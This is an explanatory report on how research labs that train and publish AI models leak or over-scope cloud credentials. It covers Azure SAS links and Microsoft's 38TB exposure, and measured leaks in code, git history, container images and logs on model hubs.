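# Leaked and over-broad cloud credentials in AI training and model distribution

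## Training and release pipelines and the credentials they use

Teams that train AI models depend on outside services for nearly every step, including cloud storage for the data, rented machines for the training and websites for sharing the result. Before answering a program's request, a service checks for a secret, a string that grants access to a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. Researchers copy these strings into notebooks, scripts and settings files, and some of those files become public. The harm from a leak depends largely on what the secret permits. For example, between 2020 and 2023, a link that Microsoft's AI researchers had published to share files gave access to the entire storage account that held them.

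A hypothetical lab illustrates where secrets are kept. Six researchers, two of them employed by a university in another country, are training a speech recogniser for a minority language and want to release it before a conference. They store their files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and rent machines with graphics processors from a different company. They will publish the model on Hugging Face, a model hub where people publish and download models, datasets and hosted applications. Hugging Face says its hub has more than two million models.

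### From data collection to release

A researcher first opens a storage account in Azure, creates a container in it (Azure's name for a bucket, a named store of files that programs reach over the internet) and uploads four terabytes of speech recordings. Azure generates two access keys for every new account, and either one gives full access to the account's data, according to Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys*. The researcher cleans the recordings in a notebook, a document that holds code and its output, and copies one key into it from the Azure website. Two colleagues need the same data, so the key also goes into a configuration file that the whole lab shares.

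The lab then runs the training job on rented machines. On Hugging Face's rental service, a job consists of a command, a container image (a packaged copy of the software the command needs), a choice of hardware and, optionally, environment variables and secrets. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The lab passes its storage key this way, along with keys for the two other services that the script uses to report results and download a base model.

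If the lab had rented its machines from the company that stores its data, it might not have needed a stored key. Amazon's cloud, AWS, delivers temporary credentials to programs that run on its machines. Programs elsewhere can also get them, but according to AWS's *Security best practices in IAM*, the customer has to arrange the delivery. AWS falls back on long-term keys for programs that cannot use temporary credentials. The lab uses a long-term key because it works immediately.

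Every hour the job saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from which training can resume, to storage. It therefore needs permission to write as well as read, and write access to working storage usually also lets it destroy data there. Hugging Face sells storage meant for checkpoints, where programs overwrite files in place. Deletion there is immediate and permanent, according to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*.

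While the job runs, the script sends error rates and settings to an experiment tracker, a website that records training runs so that researchers can compare them. The lab uses Weights & Biases, and each researcher has a personal key. According to Weights & Biases' *wandb login*, the tracker's program checks for the key in an environment variable, a settings file and a file named .netrc in the user's home folder, in that order, before prompting the user for it. Many keys are probably stored in .netrc. New users who follow *Weights & Biases*, a page in the engineering handbook of Harvard's Kempner Institute, run a login command that writes the key there.

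Once the model is good enough, a build job packages it. A build job is an automated run that tests, packages or publishes software or models, a practice engineers often call CI/CD. The lab keeps its code on GitHub, which creates a new token for each job. The token gives access only to that job's repository and expires when the job finishes, after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. It does not work on the model hub, so a researcher creates a hub token and saves it in the repository's secret store, an encrypted list from which GitHub passes values to jobs.

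The build job uses the hub token to upload the finished model. The researchers also have hub tokens on their laptops. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, logging in with the hub's command-line program saves a token to a file in a cache folder and, on request, copies it to git, the program that tracks versions of the lab's code. Finally, the lab puts a demonstration application on the hub and gives it a key for a paid translation service. Such keys are common. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on model hubs, found 253,755 secrets in use by 132,853 applications on Hugging Face, or 14.15% of the applications it examined there. On Replicate, another hub, 6,094 applications defined 11,525 secrets, mainly to synchronise training data.

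### Bearer credentials and logins

Most of the strings in this pipeline are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, with no further proof of identity. The term comes from a family of internet standards for granting access to web services. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. A program attaches the token to its request, and the server carries out the request if the token is valid and covers the operation. A copy therefore works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice that the token has been copied, because the original keeps working.

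Jones and Hardt advise against sending a token in a web address, because servers are very likely to record the address in their logs. A signed link has this weakness by design, because it is a web address with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone who has the link access cloud storage without a login.

A program uses a storage account key to sign each request and never sends the key itself, so the key is not a bearer token under a strict reading of the standard. The distinction hardly matters for leaks, because anyone who copies the key can also sign requests.

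A researcher who signs in to a cloud provider's website types a password and, if the account requires it, answers a challenge with a phone or security key. A training job that restarts overnight cannot do this, so cloud providers issue separate credentials for programs. On AWS, programs call services with access keys, which do not expire, or with temporary credentials, which last from a few minutes to several hours. Access keys give less protection than a login with a second step, because a thief can usually use a stolen key without passing another check.

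When a researcher logs in to the model hub from a terminal, they approve a short code in the browser, and the command-line program stores a token on disk. The token has a limited lifetime but renews itself as long as someone keeps using it. After that first login, the stored file is enough to authenticate as the researcher.

A program that uses a person's credential has all of that person's permissions, including those its task doesn't require. According to Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys*, a personal key gives access to every organisation its owner belongs to, so a personal tracker key on the lab's rented machine also gives access to the training records of the university that employs the key's owner. Weights & Biases also issues keys to service accounts, which are identities that belong to a program, and a team service account's key gives access to a single team.

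### Four properties of a credential

The lab's credentials differ widely in which resources they give access to, which operations they permit on those resources, how long they last, and whether their owner can revoke one (make it stop working) without cutting off anything else. The first two properties together are a credential's scope.

| Credential | Resources | Operations | Lifetime | Revocable on its own? |
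|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed link to the test file | One file | Read | Until the date set in the link | Usually not, if the account key signed it |
| Storage account key | All data in the account | Read, write, delete, create signed links | Until someone regenerates it | No: every link it signed stops too |
| Personal tracker key | Every organisation its owner belongs to | Whatever the owner may do | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if only one program uses it |
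| GitHub's build token | One repository | What the job's settings allow | One job | Ends by itself |
| Hub write token | Every repository open to its owner | Read all of them, change those the owner may change | Until someone deletes or refreshes it | Yes, if only one program uses it |

People often choose a credential's scope in a few seconds when they create it. The Hugging Face hub offers read tokens, read-and-write tokens, and "fine-grained" tokens, which the creator can limit to particular models. A plain read token covers every repository its owner can read, including private ones, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains. Since July 2026 the site has also offered presets for fine-grained tokens. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists options from "Read-Only" to "Full Access", so a fine-grained token can be as broad as any other.

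The last column of the table depends as much on how people use credentials as on the technology. If a researcher pastes one hub token into a laptop, a notebook and a build job, revoking it cuts off all three, which is why Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use. Storage keys are more awkward because when the lab regenerates an account key, every program that uses the key fails until someone updates it. Every signed link made with the old key also stops working.

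Suppose a reviewer asks to check a lab's results. The lab can send a signed, read-only link to the test file that expires after a week. If the reviewer posts the link on a public forum, strangers can download the file until the link expires, but they cannot change anything or list the files stored beside it. If the lab planned to publish the test file anyway, the leak does almost no harm.

Suppose instead that a researcher in a hurry sends the reviewer the evaluation script with the account key still in it, and the reviewer posts the script. A stranger can then read all the recordings and the speakers' consent forms in the next folder. The stranger can also replace a checkpoint, delete everything in the account, or create new signed links that keep working until the lab regenerates the key. The account also contains the shared configuration file, where somebody has saved a hub write token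 and the key for the rented machines. The stranger can use the token to alter the lab's published models, and the university's as well if the token's owner may edit both, and can use the machine key to run jobs at the lab's expense.

The reach of a credential is everything its holder can read, change or spend while it stays valid, including through other credentials found on the way. To work it out, the lab would have to list everything the key opens, search those files for further credentials, and repeat the process for each one until it found no more. Few teams could do this from memory, and the answer can change whenever a colleague saves a file. Microsoft's website gives the scope of the account key, but the key's reach also depends on what six people have stored in the account.

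Least privilege is the rule that a credential should permit only what its task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. The lab's training job would get a credential that could only read the folder of recordings and add files to the folder of checkpoints, and only for the thirty hours of the run. A program can come close to this by requesting short-lived credentials at the start of each run.

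### Why research teams choose broad credentials

The explanation below is based on how the tools work and what their makers advise. The later measurements cover ordinary software.

A research team's access rules are usually tidiest in git, but its largest files do not fit there. Git keeps every past version of a file, so an hourly checkpoint would soon fill any repository. Hugging Face (2026) said it introduced storage buckets because checkpoints and processed data change often, arrive from many jobs at once and rarely need version control. The narrow token that GitHub issues for each job is of no use outside git, so the team needs a second credential for the storage. The team also cannot grant access file by file, because most of the files do not exist when the job starts. It has to grant access to a folder, a container or the whole account. The whole account is the easiest, since the Azure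 website shows the account key with a copy button beside it. Moving to Hugging Face's buckets would not remove the problem, because a researcher can end up with two credentials there. According to Hugging Face's *Stop Abusing Git for ML Data*, the buckets accept the tools that people use with Amazon's storage, and a researcher connects those tools with access keys made from a hub token.

Projects often share one storage account because datasets are expensive to copy and a single bill is easier to manage. A key created for one project then also gives access to the others. Working with outside collaborators also encourages people to share broad credentials. The two researchers abroad have no login in the lab's cloud, and setting one up may take an administrator days, whereas someone can send them a key or a link in a chat message. Even when both sides have accounts, a broad credential is quicker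 to set up. When Hugging Face announced fine-grained tokens in 2024, it gave the example of a person who works with an outside organisation through an ordinary write token, which exposes everything that person can access.

Deadlines also encourage broad permissions. Writing a narrow permission requires knowing in advance which operations the code will perform, and research code changes daily. If the permission is too narrow, the job stops at night and the lab loses a day of rented machines, whereas an overly broad permission causes no visible problem. AWS itself allows that users "might start with broad permissions" while they explore what a program needs, and reduce them as the work matures. A research project may end before anyone does so.

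Studies of software developers fit this account. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 109 developers and interviewed another 14 who had experienced leaks. Of those surveyed, 30.3% had come across leaked secrets. The needs it identified included protective measures that take little effort to adopt.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications built from small functions that AWS runs on demand. They used the source code to work out which permissions each application needed, then compared these with the permissions its developers had granted. The median application needed one permission and had nine. 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed, and 88.6% applied a single set of permissions to all their functions. In one application, a task list with five functions, each function needed one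 permission but had six, so the function for displaying tasks could also delete them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the broad grants partly to developers' wish to deploy quickly.

Their method can miss permissions that the code uses only indirectly, so it may somewhat underestimate the permissions needed, although they adjusted for this. The larger uncertainty is how far the result applies to training scripts. The applications studied are finished enough for their developers to have listed the permissions in a file. A training script that runs for one weekend on a borrowed key has no such file, so a study of this design would not include it.

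## How one signed storage link can open a whole account

The lab's reviewer needed a signed link to one test file. With a few different settings, the same Azure feature would have produced a link that let anyone read, change or delete everything in the lab's account for twenty-five years. Microsoft's AI researchers published a link this broad in 2020.

Microsoft calls the signed part of such a link a shared access signature (SAS) token. It is the text after the question mark in the web address. Azure can check a request using the token and the account's key, without keeping a list of the links people have made. As a result, links are quick to create but hard to find and cancel.

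### How Azure signs a link

Suppose a researcher at the lab wants to share some files in a hurry. On the storage account's page on the Azure website, the researcher ticks boxes for what the link may do, picks two dates and presses a button. The website returns this token, shown here with the signature left out:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl&st=2026-03-02T09:00:00Z&se=2051-03-02T09:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=...
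```

The fields have the following meanings, according to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sv` (version) | 2022-11-02 | Which version of the storage service's rules applies |
| `ss` (services) | b | Blob Storage, the service that holds containers of files |
| `srt` (resource types) | sco | Operations on the service as a whole, on containers and on single files |
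| `sp` (permissions) | rwdl | Read, write, delete and list |
| `st` (start) | 2 March 2026 | When the link begins to work |
| `se` (expiry) | 2 March 2051 | When it stops working |
| `spr` (protocol) | https | Encrypted connections only |
| `sig` (signature) | ... | Proof that someone with the account key chose these values |

An optional field, `sip`, restricts a link to certain internet addresses. The researcher left it empty, so this one works from anywhere.

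To produce the signature, the browser first writes out the account's name and the chosen values in a fixed order, one to a line, with an empty line for each optional field that the researcher skipped:

```
speechlab
rwdl
b
sco
2026-03-02T09:00:00Z
2051-03-02T09:00:00Z
(empty: no restriction on internet addresses)
https
2022-11-02
(empty: no encryption setting)
```

It then feeds this string and the account key into HMAC-SHA256, a standard function that mixes a message with a secret key and returns 32 bytes. If K is the account key and S is the string, then

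sig = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(K, S))

where Base64 is a way of writing bytes as ordinary characters. Someone without the key cannot work out the right signature for a different string, and cannot recover the key from links they have seen.

When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds the string from the fields in the link, computes a signature with its own copy of the key and compares it with the signature in the link. If they match, Azure checks whether the request falls within the link's time limits and permissions. Changing the expiry year from 2051 to 2061, or adding a permission, changes the string, so the signatures no longer match.

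The signed string contains the account name but no folder or file name. The researcher may publish the token attached to the end of a single model's address, and most readers will only download that model. But anyone who copies the token can attach it to the account's address instead and request a list of containers. Azure will accept the request because the researcher's signature does not cover the address.

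### Narrowing the link to one file for one hour

The token above is an account SAS, which has no field for specifying a single file, so the researcher cannot limit it to one. Setting `srt=o` and `sp=r` would stop its holder from listing, changing or deleting anything, but they could still read any file in the account whose address they knew or guessed.

For a single file, the researcher needs a service SAS, which has slightly different fields:

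```
sp=r&st=2026-03-02T09:00:00Z&se=2026-03-02T10:00:00Z&spr=https&sv=2022-11-02&sr=b&sig=...
```

The field `sr` replaces `ss` and `srt`. Its value, `b`, stands for blob, Azure's word for a stored file. Microsoft's *Create a service SAS* explains that the string to sign also includes the file's path, here `/blob/speechlab/evaluation/test.zip`, so the token fails if appended to any other address. The holder can only read the file, and only for an hour. If the researcher also set `sip` to the reviewer's IP address, a copy of the link posted on a forum would be useless to almost everyone.

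Microsoft (2023) recommends a lifetime of one hour or less for every SAS link. This works better for a program that requests a new link before each download than for a reviewer who opens an emailed link the next morning. Before the February 2012 storage version, Azure limited links to one hour unless a policy stored on the container governed them.

A service SAS can also cover a whole container, so the lab could bring its training job close to least privilege with two links, one for reading the recordings and one for adding checkpoints. But programs often upload large files in blocks, and block uploads fall under Microsoft's write permission, which also allows overwriting. The checkpoint link may therefore have to grant more access than the job needs.

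### Account, service and user delegation SAS

The account key signs both types of link, so anyone who creates even the narrowest link must hold a key that gives full access to the account. Microsoft acknowledged in 2019, in *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs*, that services issuing links sometimes received full control of an account when they needed only to read part of it.

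To make a user delegation SAS, a person or program logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and asks Azure for a signing key. The key lasts at most seven days, and links signed with it stop working when it expires. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the holder gets only the permissions that both the link and the signer's own account include. If a researcher who can only read the recordings signs a link that lists read and delete permissions, the holder can only read them.

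| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | Account key | Account key | Temporary key tied to a login |
| Widest scope in Blob Storage | Whole service | One container | One container |
| Longest lifetime | No limit unless the account's owner sets one | No limit unless the account's owner sets one | Seven days |
| How the owner revokes it | Regenerate the account key, or stop the account accepting such keys | Change or delete its stored access policy; without one, as for an account SAS | Revoke the temporary key or remove the signer's permissions |

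A stored access policy is a named set of limits that Azure keeps on a container. A service SAS can refer to the policy by name, in a field called `si`, and take its expiry date and permissions from it. The owner can then shorten the lifetime of a link already shared, or delete the policy to disable every link that refers to it. Each container can have up to five policies. Microsoft warns that creating a new policy under the old name reactivates the old links, provided the links themselves have not expired. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, neither an account SAS nor a user delegation SAS can use a stored access policy.

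Revoking a user delegation SAS does not disrupt programs that use the account key, but it may not take effect immediately. Azure caches signing keys and permissions, so a revoked link can keep working until Azure refreshes the cache.

Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage also offer signed links, but neither has an equivalent of the account SAS, so a single careless link exposes much less. Each signature covers one address and one kind of request, such as downloading a particular file. Under both companies' current signing schemes, a link lasts at most seven days, and it stops working sooner if the identity that signed it loses its own permission. As in Azure, a program can compute these signatures on its own machine, so the providers keep no list of links.

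### Why an account SAS leaves no record

Anyone with the account key can create an account SAS token on their own computer. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the cloud security company that found Microsoft's link, explains that when someone creates a token on the Azure website, their browser downloads the account key and computes the signature. A script that already has the key can do the same offline. Azure keeps no record of the token or its creation, so an administrator cannot look up which tokens exist or who made them.

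Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* documents an operation in Azure's management service that returns an account SAS. Requests for this operation pass through Azure, but nobody has to use it to create a token. Owners can also log how people use SAS tokens, but they have to turn logging on for each account, and Wiz points out that it can be expensive on a busy one. The logs do not show tokens that nobody has used yet.

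Because Azure keeps no record of the link, it has no entry to delete, and the signature will match for as long as the key stays the same. The owner revokes the link by regenerating the key. Azure then computes a different signature from the same fields, so the link fails along with everything else that depends on the old key. A team that has lost track of its links cannot tell in advance what regenerating the key will break.

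Wiz cites a Microsoft report on attackers who got into a storage account and then signed their own powerful SAS tokens so they could get back in. The account's owner could remove the attackers' logins and see no sign of the tokens.

### Microsoft's exposed link, 2020–2023

The repository robust-models-transfer belonged to Microsoft's AI research division and offered code and models for image recognition. Its instructions for downloading the models included an Azure address that ended in an account SAS.

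According to Wiz's timeline, the token first appeared in the repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, the day after it expired, someone changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. The date is part of the signed string, so they must have signed a new token with the account key. The expiry had given the team a chance to reconsider the link, but they renewed it for thirty years, probably because the downloads had stopped working and someone wanted to prevent that from happening again.

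The token gave full control of the entire storage account, so anyone who had it could read, overwrite and delete files. Besides the public models, the account contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 Microsoft Teams messages from 359 employees. A stranger could also have replaced the models that people downloaded by following the instructions, and files in the models' format can run code when a program loads them. The storage account looked private to anyone who inspected its settings, because a signed link works even when public access is off.

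Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it to Microsoft on 22 June 2023. Microsoft invalidated the token on 24 June. A replacement token appeared on GitHub on 7 July, so the download address in the instructions presumably did not work for thirteen days. On 16 August, Microsoft finished investigating the possible impact, and the incident became public on 18 September.

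Microsoft's scanner, which rescans the full history of public repositories in the company's own and affiliated organisations, had detected the exact link before Wiz reported it. Microsoft said the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive" and that it had fixed the cause. It did not explain the mistake or give the date of the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether a correct reading would have shortened the exposure by days or by years.

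A separate check, which Microsoft supplies to GitHub's scanning service, flagged SAS links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. A link to published models would not clearly fit that description. After the incident, Microsoft extended the check to any SAS token that may last too long or grant too many permissions.

Microsoft described the damage more narrowly than Wiz did. It said the exposed information was unique to two former employees and their workstations, no customer data was exposed, and no other internal services were at risk. The companies agree about the backups and the Teams messages. Microsoft's statement does not mention the passwords and secret keys, although they determined what else someone could access through the link. If they had stopped working by the time anyone could have copied them, Microsoft's conclusion is sound. Microsoft was well placed to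 check this but published no details.

The statement also leaves open whether anyone used the link before Wiz did. TechTarget quoted Wiz's Shir Tamari as saying that practically anyone could have discovered and exploited it. Even Microsoft may not be able to answer the question fully, because Azure keeps only 93 days of summary figures by default and keeps detailed logs only if the owner has turned them on.

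### The dispute over the design

Wiz concluded that account SAS tokens are unsafe for sharing files outside an organisation and that owners should guard them as carefully as the account key. It reasoned that a token can last forever, administrators cannot see it, and nobody can revoke it individually. Microsoft replied that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability. It said that a researcher had accidentally published an overly permissive token, and that customers could avoid the same mistake by giving links the smallest possible scope, keeping them short-lived and planning for revocation.

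The two companies agree on nearly all the facts. Azure enforced the token exactly as signed, and nobody bypassed a check, so there was no vulnerability in the usual sense. Wiz objects to how easily such a mistake can happen and how long it can stay hidden.

In Microsoft's defence, better options existed in 2020. A read-only service SAS on the models' container, tied to a stored access policy, would have let the same people download the models. It would not have exposed the backups if they sat in other containers. The user delegation SAS was also already available as a preview. Azure's default SAS lifetime is eight hours, according to Cloudaware, a vendor of cloud management software, so someone would have had to choose an expiry date in 2051 deliberately.

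But Microsoft's advice is poorly suited to the researchers' task. A public download page needs a link that works for years, whereas Microsoft recommends links that last an hour or less, and a user delegation SAS expires after seven days. According to CybersecAsia, Wiz's Ami Luttwak proposed a simpler approach, which is never to use SAS tokens to share files from a private storage account and to put public files in a completely separate public account. The download link then contains no secret, and a mistake can expose only what the team has put in that account. However, Microsoft's current guidance recommends disabling anonymous access on all storage accounts. A team that follows this advice strictly has no simple way to publish a model directly from Azure.

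Others at Microsoft made the same mistake as the image-recognition researchers. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes overly permissive SAS tokens that would have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance program for Windows. The design of SAS tokens is probably partly to blame, since staff at the company that designed them made the same error in unrelated projects.

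Microsoft's advice has since moved closer to Wiz's view. It now recommends that customers stop their storage accounts from accepting account keys, which would also disable account SAS tokens. In *Azure Storage APIs gain Entra ID and RBAC support*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, Chen (2025) argued that SAS tokens and account keys rely on static keys that can be more vulnerable to misuse than login-based credentials.

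### Azure's defaults and controls in 2026

As of 2026, Azure's default settings still let a researcher sign a link that gives full control of a storage account and expires in thirty years. According to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*, a storage account accepts requests signed with its account key unless the owner turns this off. Doing so disables all account SAS and service SAS links, but user delegation SAS links still work.

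Disabling Shared Key authorization can be disruptive because some Azure services use the account key and would lose access to the data. Microsoft suggests that owners first check their logs to see which programs depend on the key. The logs do not distinguish between the three types of SAS, so an owner who sees SAS traffic cannot immediately tell how much of it would stop. For organisations with many accounts, Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* describes a rule that either reports accounts that still accept the key or prevents people from creating them.

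Owners can also set a maximum lifetime for SAS links. Azure measures a link's lifetime from its start time to its expiry time, and treats a link without a start time as a violation. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation described the limit only as a recommendation to people creating links. According to the current version, *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, owners can block links that exceed it. A seven-day limit with blocking turned on would have stopped the 2051 token from working. But the limit is optional, and by default Azure allows requests that violate it and records the violations only if the owner has set up logging. Blocking does not apply to a service SAS with a stored access policy.

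Microsoft has changed a different default. Chakraborti (2023), in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*, announced that new accounts would no longer allow anonymous access unless their owners enabled it. The change had reached all regions by January 2024. It protects against people making containers public by accident, but it would not have affected the researchers' link, which carried its own permission.

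Microsoft has extended the user delegation SAS from Blob Storage to Azure's tables, queues and file shares, so fewer tasks require a link signed with the account key. In 2026 the company also began previewing a user-bound version, in which the link's creator names the person who may use it. That person has to log in through Entra ID, so the link is no longer a bearer credential, and a copy in a public repository would be useless to anyone else. The named person can belong to a different organisation, so the lab could send such a link to its reviewer at another university if the reviewer had an Entra login. The lab could not use one to release a model publicly.

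## How credentials get into published code, applications and logs

Microsoft's researchers deliberately put their link in the download instructions, but other credentials become public by accident, often in files that their owners have forgotten or believe they have deleted. The lab with the speech recogniser could leak a key in at least seven ways while preparing its release, and reading the finished code would reveal only some of them.

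### Keys typed into code and notebooks

A researcher who wants to test a script quickly may type a key directly into it, which programmers call hard-coding, and later upload the file with the key still there. A key is easier to overlook in a notebook. If the researcher printed the key to check it, the copy stays in the notebook's saved output until they rerun or clear that cell, even after they remove the key from the code.

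*Your Space is My Zone* measured how often hosted applications contain hard-coded secrets. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the research team gathered data on 972,546 public applications: 938,602 on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. They downloaded source code from Hugging Face and ModelScope, and container images for about three-quarters of the applications on Hugging Face and Replicate. They searched the text files with KeySentinel, a secret scanner (software that looks for strings resembling secrets) that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*.

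The search found 3,418 unique tokens in 4,846 applications. The most common types were RSA private keys (662), Alibaba Cloud keys (145) and Hugging Face tokens (125). Most of the tokens were in the source code of Hugging Face applications. There are fewer tokens than applications because people reuse tokens; one developer had put the same OpenAI key in three applications. The study does not report how many of the 3,418 tokens were live secrets, meaning leaked secrets that the provider still accepted when tested.

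The team also found 65 applications that checked visitors' passwords against one written in the code. Replicate doesn't charge for the start-up time of public applications, which may tempt developers to publish an application they want to keep private and protect it with a password. Anyone who downloads the image can read the password. On Hugging Face, an application from Wichita State University that helped students choose a major had a hard-coded password for the page where staff could see students' submissions.

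Settings files are another common place for keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by a company that sells secret scanning, counted 24,008 unique secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 worked when GitGuardian tested them. Developers often follow setup guides that tell them to put the key in the settings file, then upload that file with the rest of the project.

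Before any of these studies, the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for leaked model hub tokens, as Lanyado (2023) described in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so Lasso searched separately for each possible pair of letters at the start of a token. It then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that reports who owns it and what it permits. Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, of which 655 had write access, 77 of them to organisations' accounts. Many of the owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

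### Git history and deleted forks

If someone in the lab deletes a storage key from a script, the key remains in an earlier commit (a saved set of changes), and anyone who copies the full repository gets it. A lab that makes its private repository public when its paper appears also publishes every key ever committed there.

People seem to be less careful in private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. The company thinks developers assume a secret is safe in a repository outsiders cannot see, and put off removing it.

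A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so a commit from a deleted fork can remain available to anyone who has the commit's identifier. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a Hugging Face token from a deleted fork that gave access to about 1,000 of an AI company's private models. Whoever deleted the fork may well have thought that doing so removed the token.

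Software packages have a similar problem, because old versions usually stay available after a new one comes out. Zhou and colleagues followed packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, through successive updates. Developers had not removed the secrets in 85.91% of the packages, had added more in 8.84%, and had removed secrets in only 4.09%.

### Employees' personal repositories

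A researcher at the lab might copy the training script to a personal GitHub account to work on it at home. The lab's administrator would miss this copy even if they scanned the lab's own repositories every night.

For its November 2025 report on the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, Wiz searched employees' own accounts as well as the companies' accounts. It started with the public members of each company's GitHub organisation. It then looked for other likely employees among the organisation's followers, code contributors, accounts with the company's name in their profile, and related accounts on Hugging Face and npm, a collection of JavaScript packages. After checking who these people were, Wiz searched their public repositories and gists (short files shared on GitHub), along with the companies' own repositories. The search covered commit histories, deleted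 forks and build logs.

Wiz found verified secrets for 65% of the companies it analysed, excluding a few with no GitHub presence. One company with 14 members on GitHub and no public repositories had a leak, while Wiz found none for a company with 28 members and 60 public repositories. The 65% includes leaks from staff's personal accounts, and Wiz does not give a separate figure for the companies' official repositories.

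Employees of the company with the 1,000 exposed models had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that gave access to the training data of many private models. LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, had leaked keys to its monitoring service in Python scripts, notebooks and settings files. Some of those keys carried permission to manage the whole organisation. LangChain and the voice company ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or received no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports.

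Contractors can leak a client's keys in the same way. GitGuardian found that developers linked to 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 secrets that it rated critical or highly sensitive. It says developers often build prototypes for company projects under their personal accounts, sometimes with real credentials.

### Container image layers

Each step in building a container image adds a layer. If the lab copies its settings file into the image in one step and deletes it in the next, the running application cannot access the file, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

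*Your Space is My Zone* found 357 unique tokens in the images of Hugging Face applications and 393 in those on Replicate. Replicate developers build the image on their own computers before uploading it, so it can include files they never meant to publish.

Images also spread secrets because people build new images on top of existing ones. The image for an official Replicate application that adapts an image generator contained a Hugging Face token belonging to the Replicate team's official account. The same token appeared in the images of 76 other applications. *Your Space is My Zone* attributes repeated tokens to developers building on the same base image. Replicate's training feature may also have contributed, because it copies a training application's code into each new application it creates. The owners of those 76 applications had not entered the token themselves and had little reason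 to look for it.

GitGuardian examined images on servers that organisations had left open to the internet by mistake. It found secrets in 18% of the images, compared with 12% of the code repositories on similarly exposed servers. The secrets in images were also somewhat more likely to work (15% against 12% overall, and 60% against 47% for cloud credentials). GitGuardian attributes this to images being closer to the systems an organisation actually runs. Some of the credentials still worked after the owners had closed the servers to the public.

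### Runtime logs

Hugging Face advises developers to keep secrets out of their code by entering them in the application's settings. When the application starts, the platform passes it each secret as an environment variable. The application can still print the value, however. For example, a developer trying to find out why a translation service rejects a request might add a line that prints the key, which puts the key in the runtime log, the record of the application's output.

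GitHub replaces registered secrets in build logs with a placeholder. None of the three platforms studied in *Your Space is My Zone* hid secrets effectively. Hugging Face hid only its own tokens, which begin with "hf_". Only an application's developers saw the button for opening its log, but any user could get a token from one of Hugging Face's APIs to read the log of any public application. Replicate's logs were also readable without permission, although finding one required a random 26-character identifier. ModelScope let only administrators read its logs. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face, which had not fixed it when they wrote the paper.

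The researchers used software to trace whether a value from an application's secret settings could reach a command that prints or logs it, rather than searching the logs of a million applications for secrets. The software flagged 936 applications on Hugging Face whose developers had stored their secrets as the platform recommends. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, or 18.8%. In many of the others, the code printed only part of the secret, such as the first five characters of a key, or printed it only when a request to an outside service failed.

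If the other 436 applications are similar, the 936 include about 176 confirmed leaks. Not all of these would expose credentials. The paper's examples include a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) and the address of an Azure service, which developers had stored as secrets but which would not necessarily let anyone in. The figure may also miss some credentials, because an application that prints its key only after a failed request may leak it the next time the service is down.

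The tracing software also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 100 unflagged applications from a group of 879 with especially risky code and found two that wrote secrets to their logs. If 2% of the about 30,000 unflagged applications that use secrets and write logs also leaked them, there would be another 600 leaks, more than three times the estimated 176. The true rate is probably lower, since the sample came from the riskiest group, and two cases are a weak basis for any estimate. Still, the true number of leaks could be higher or lower than 936. The researchers confirmed no leaks of stored secrets among the 3,772 Replicate applications whose logs they could read.

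Logs can also capture credentials that the developer never handles. When someone opens a Hugging Face application that is private or has Dev Mode, a remote editing feature, turned on, the platform adds an access token to the web address. Common web server programs record every address by default, a risk that Jones and Hardt warned about in 2012. Of 1,807 public applications with Dev Mode on, 15 exposed such tokens in their logs, and a stranger with one could change the application's code. Another 138 applications appeared to log credentials that visitors typed in, such as their own OpenAI keys.

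### Cached token files

The Hugging Face and Weights & Biases programs save credentials in a user's home folder at login. If a member of the lab uploads that whole folder as a backup, or copies it into a dataset by mistake, the credentials are included.

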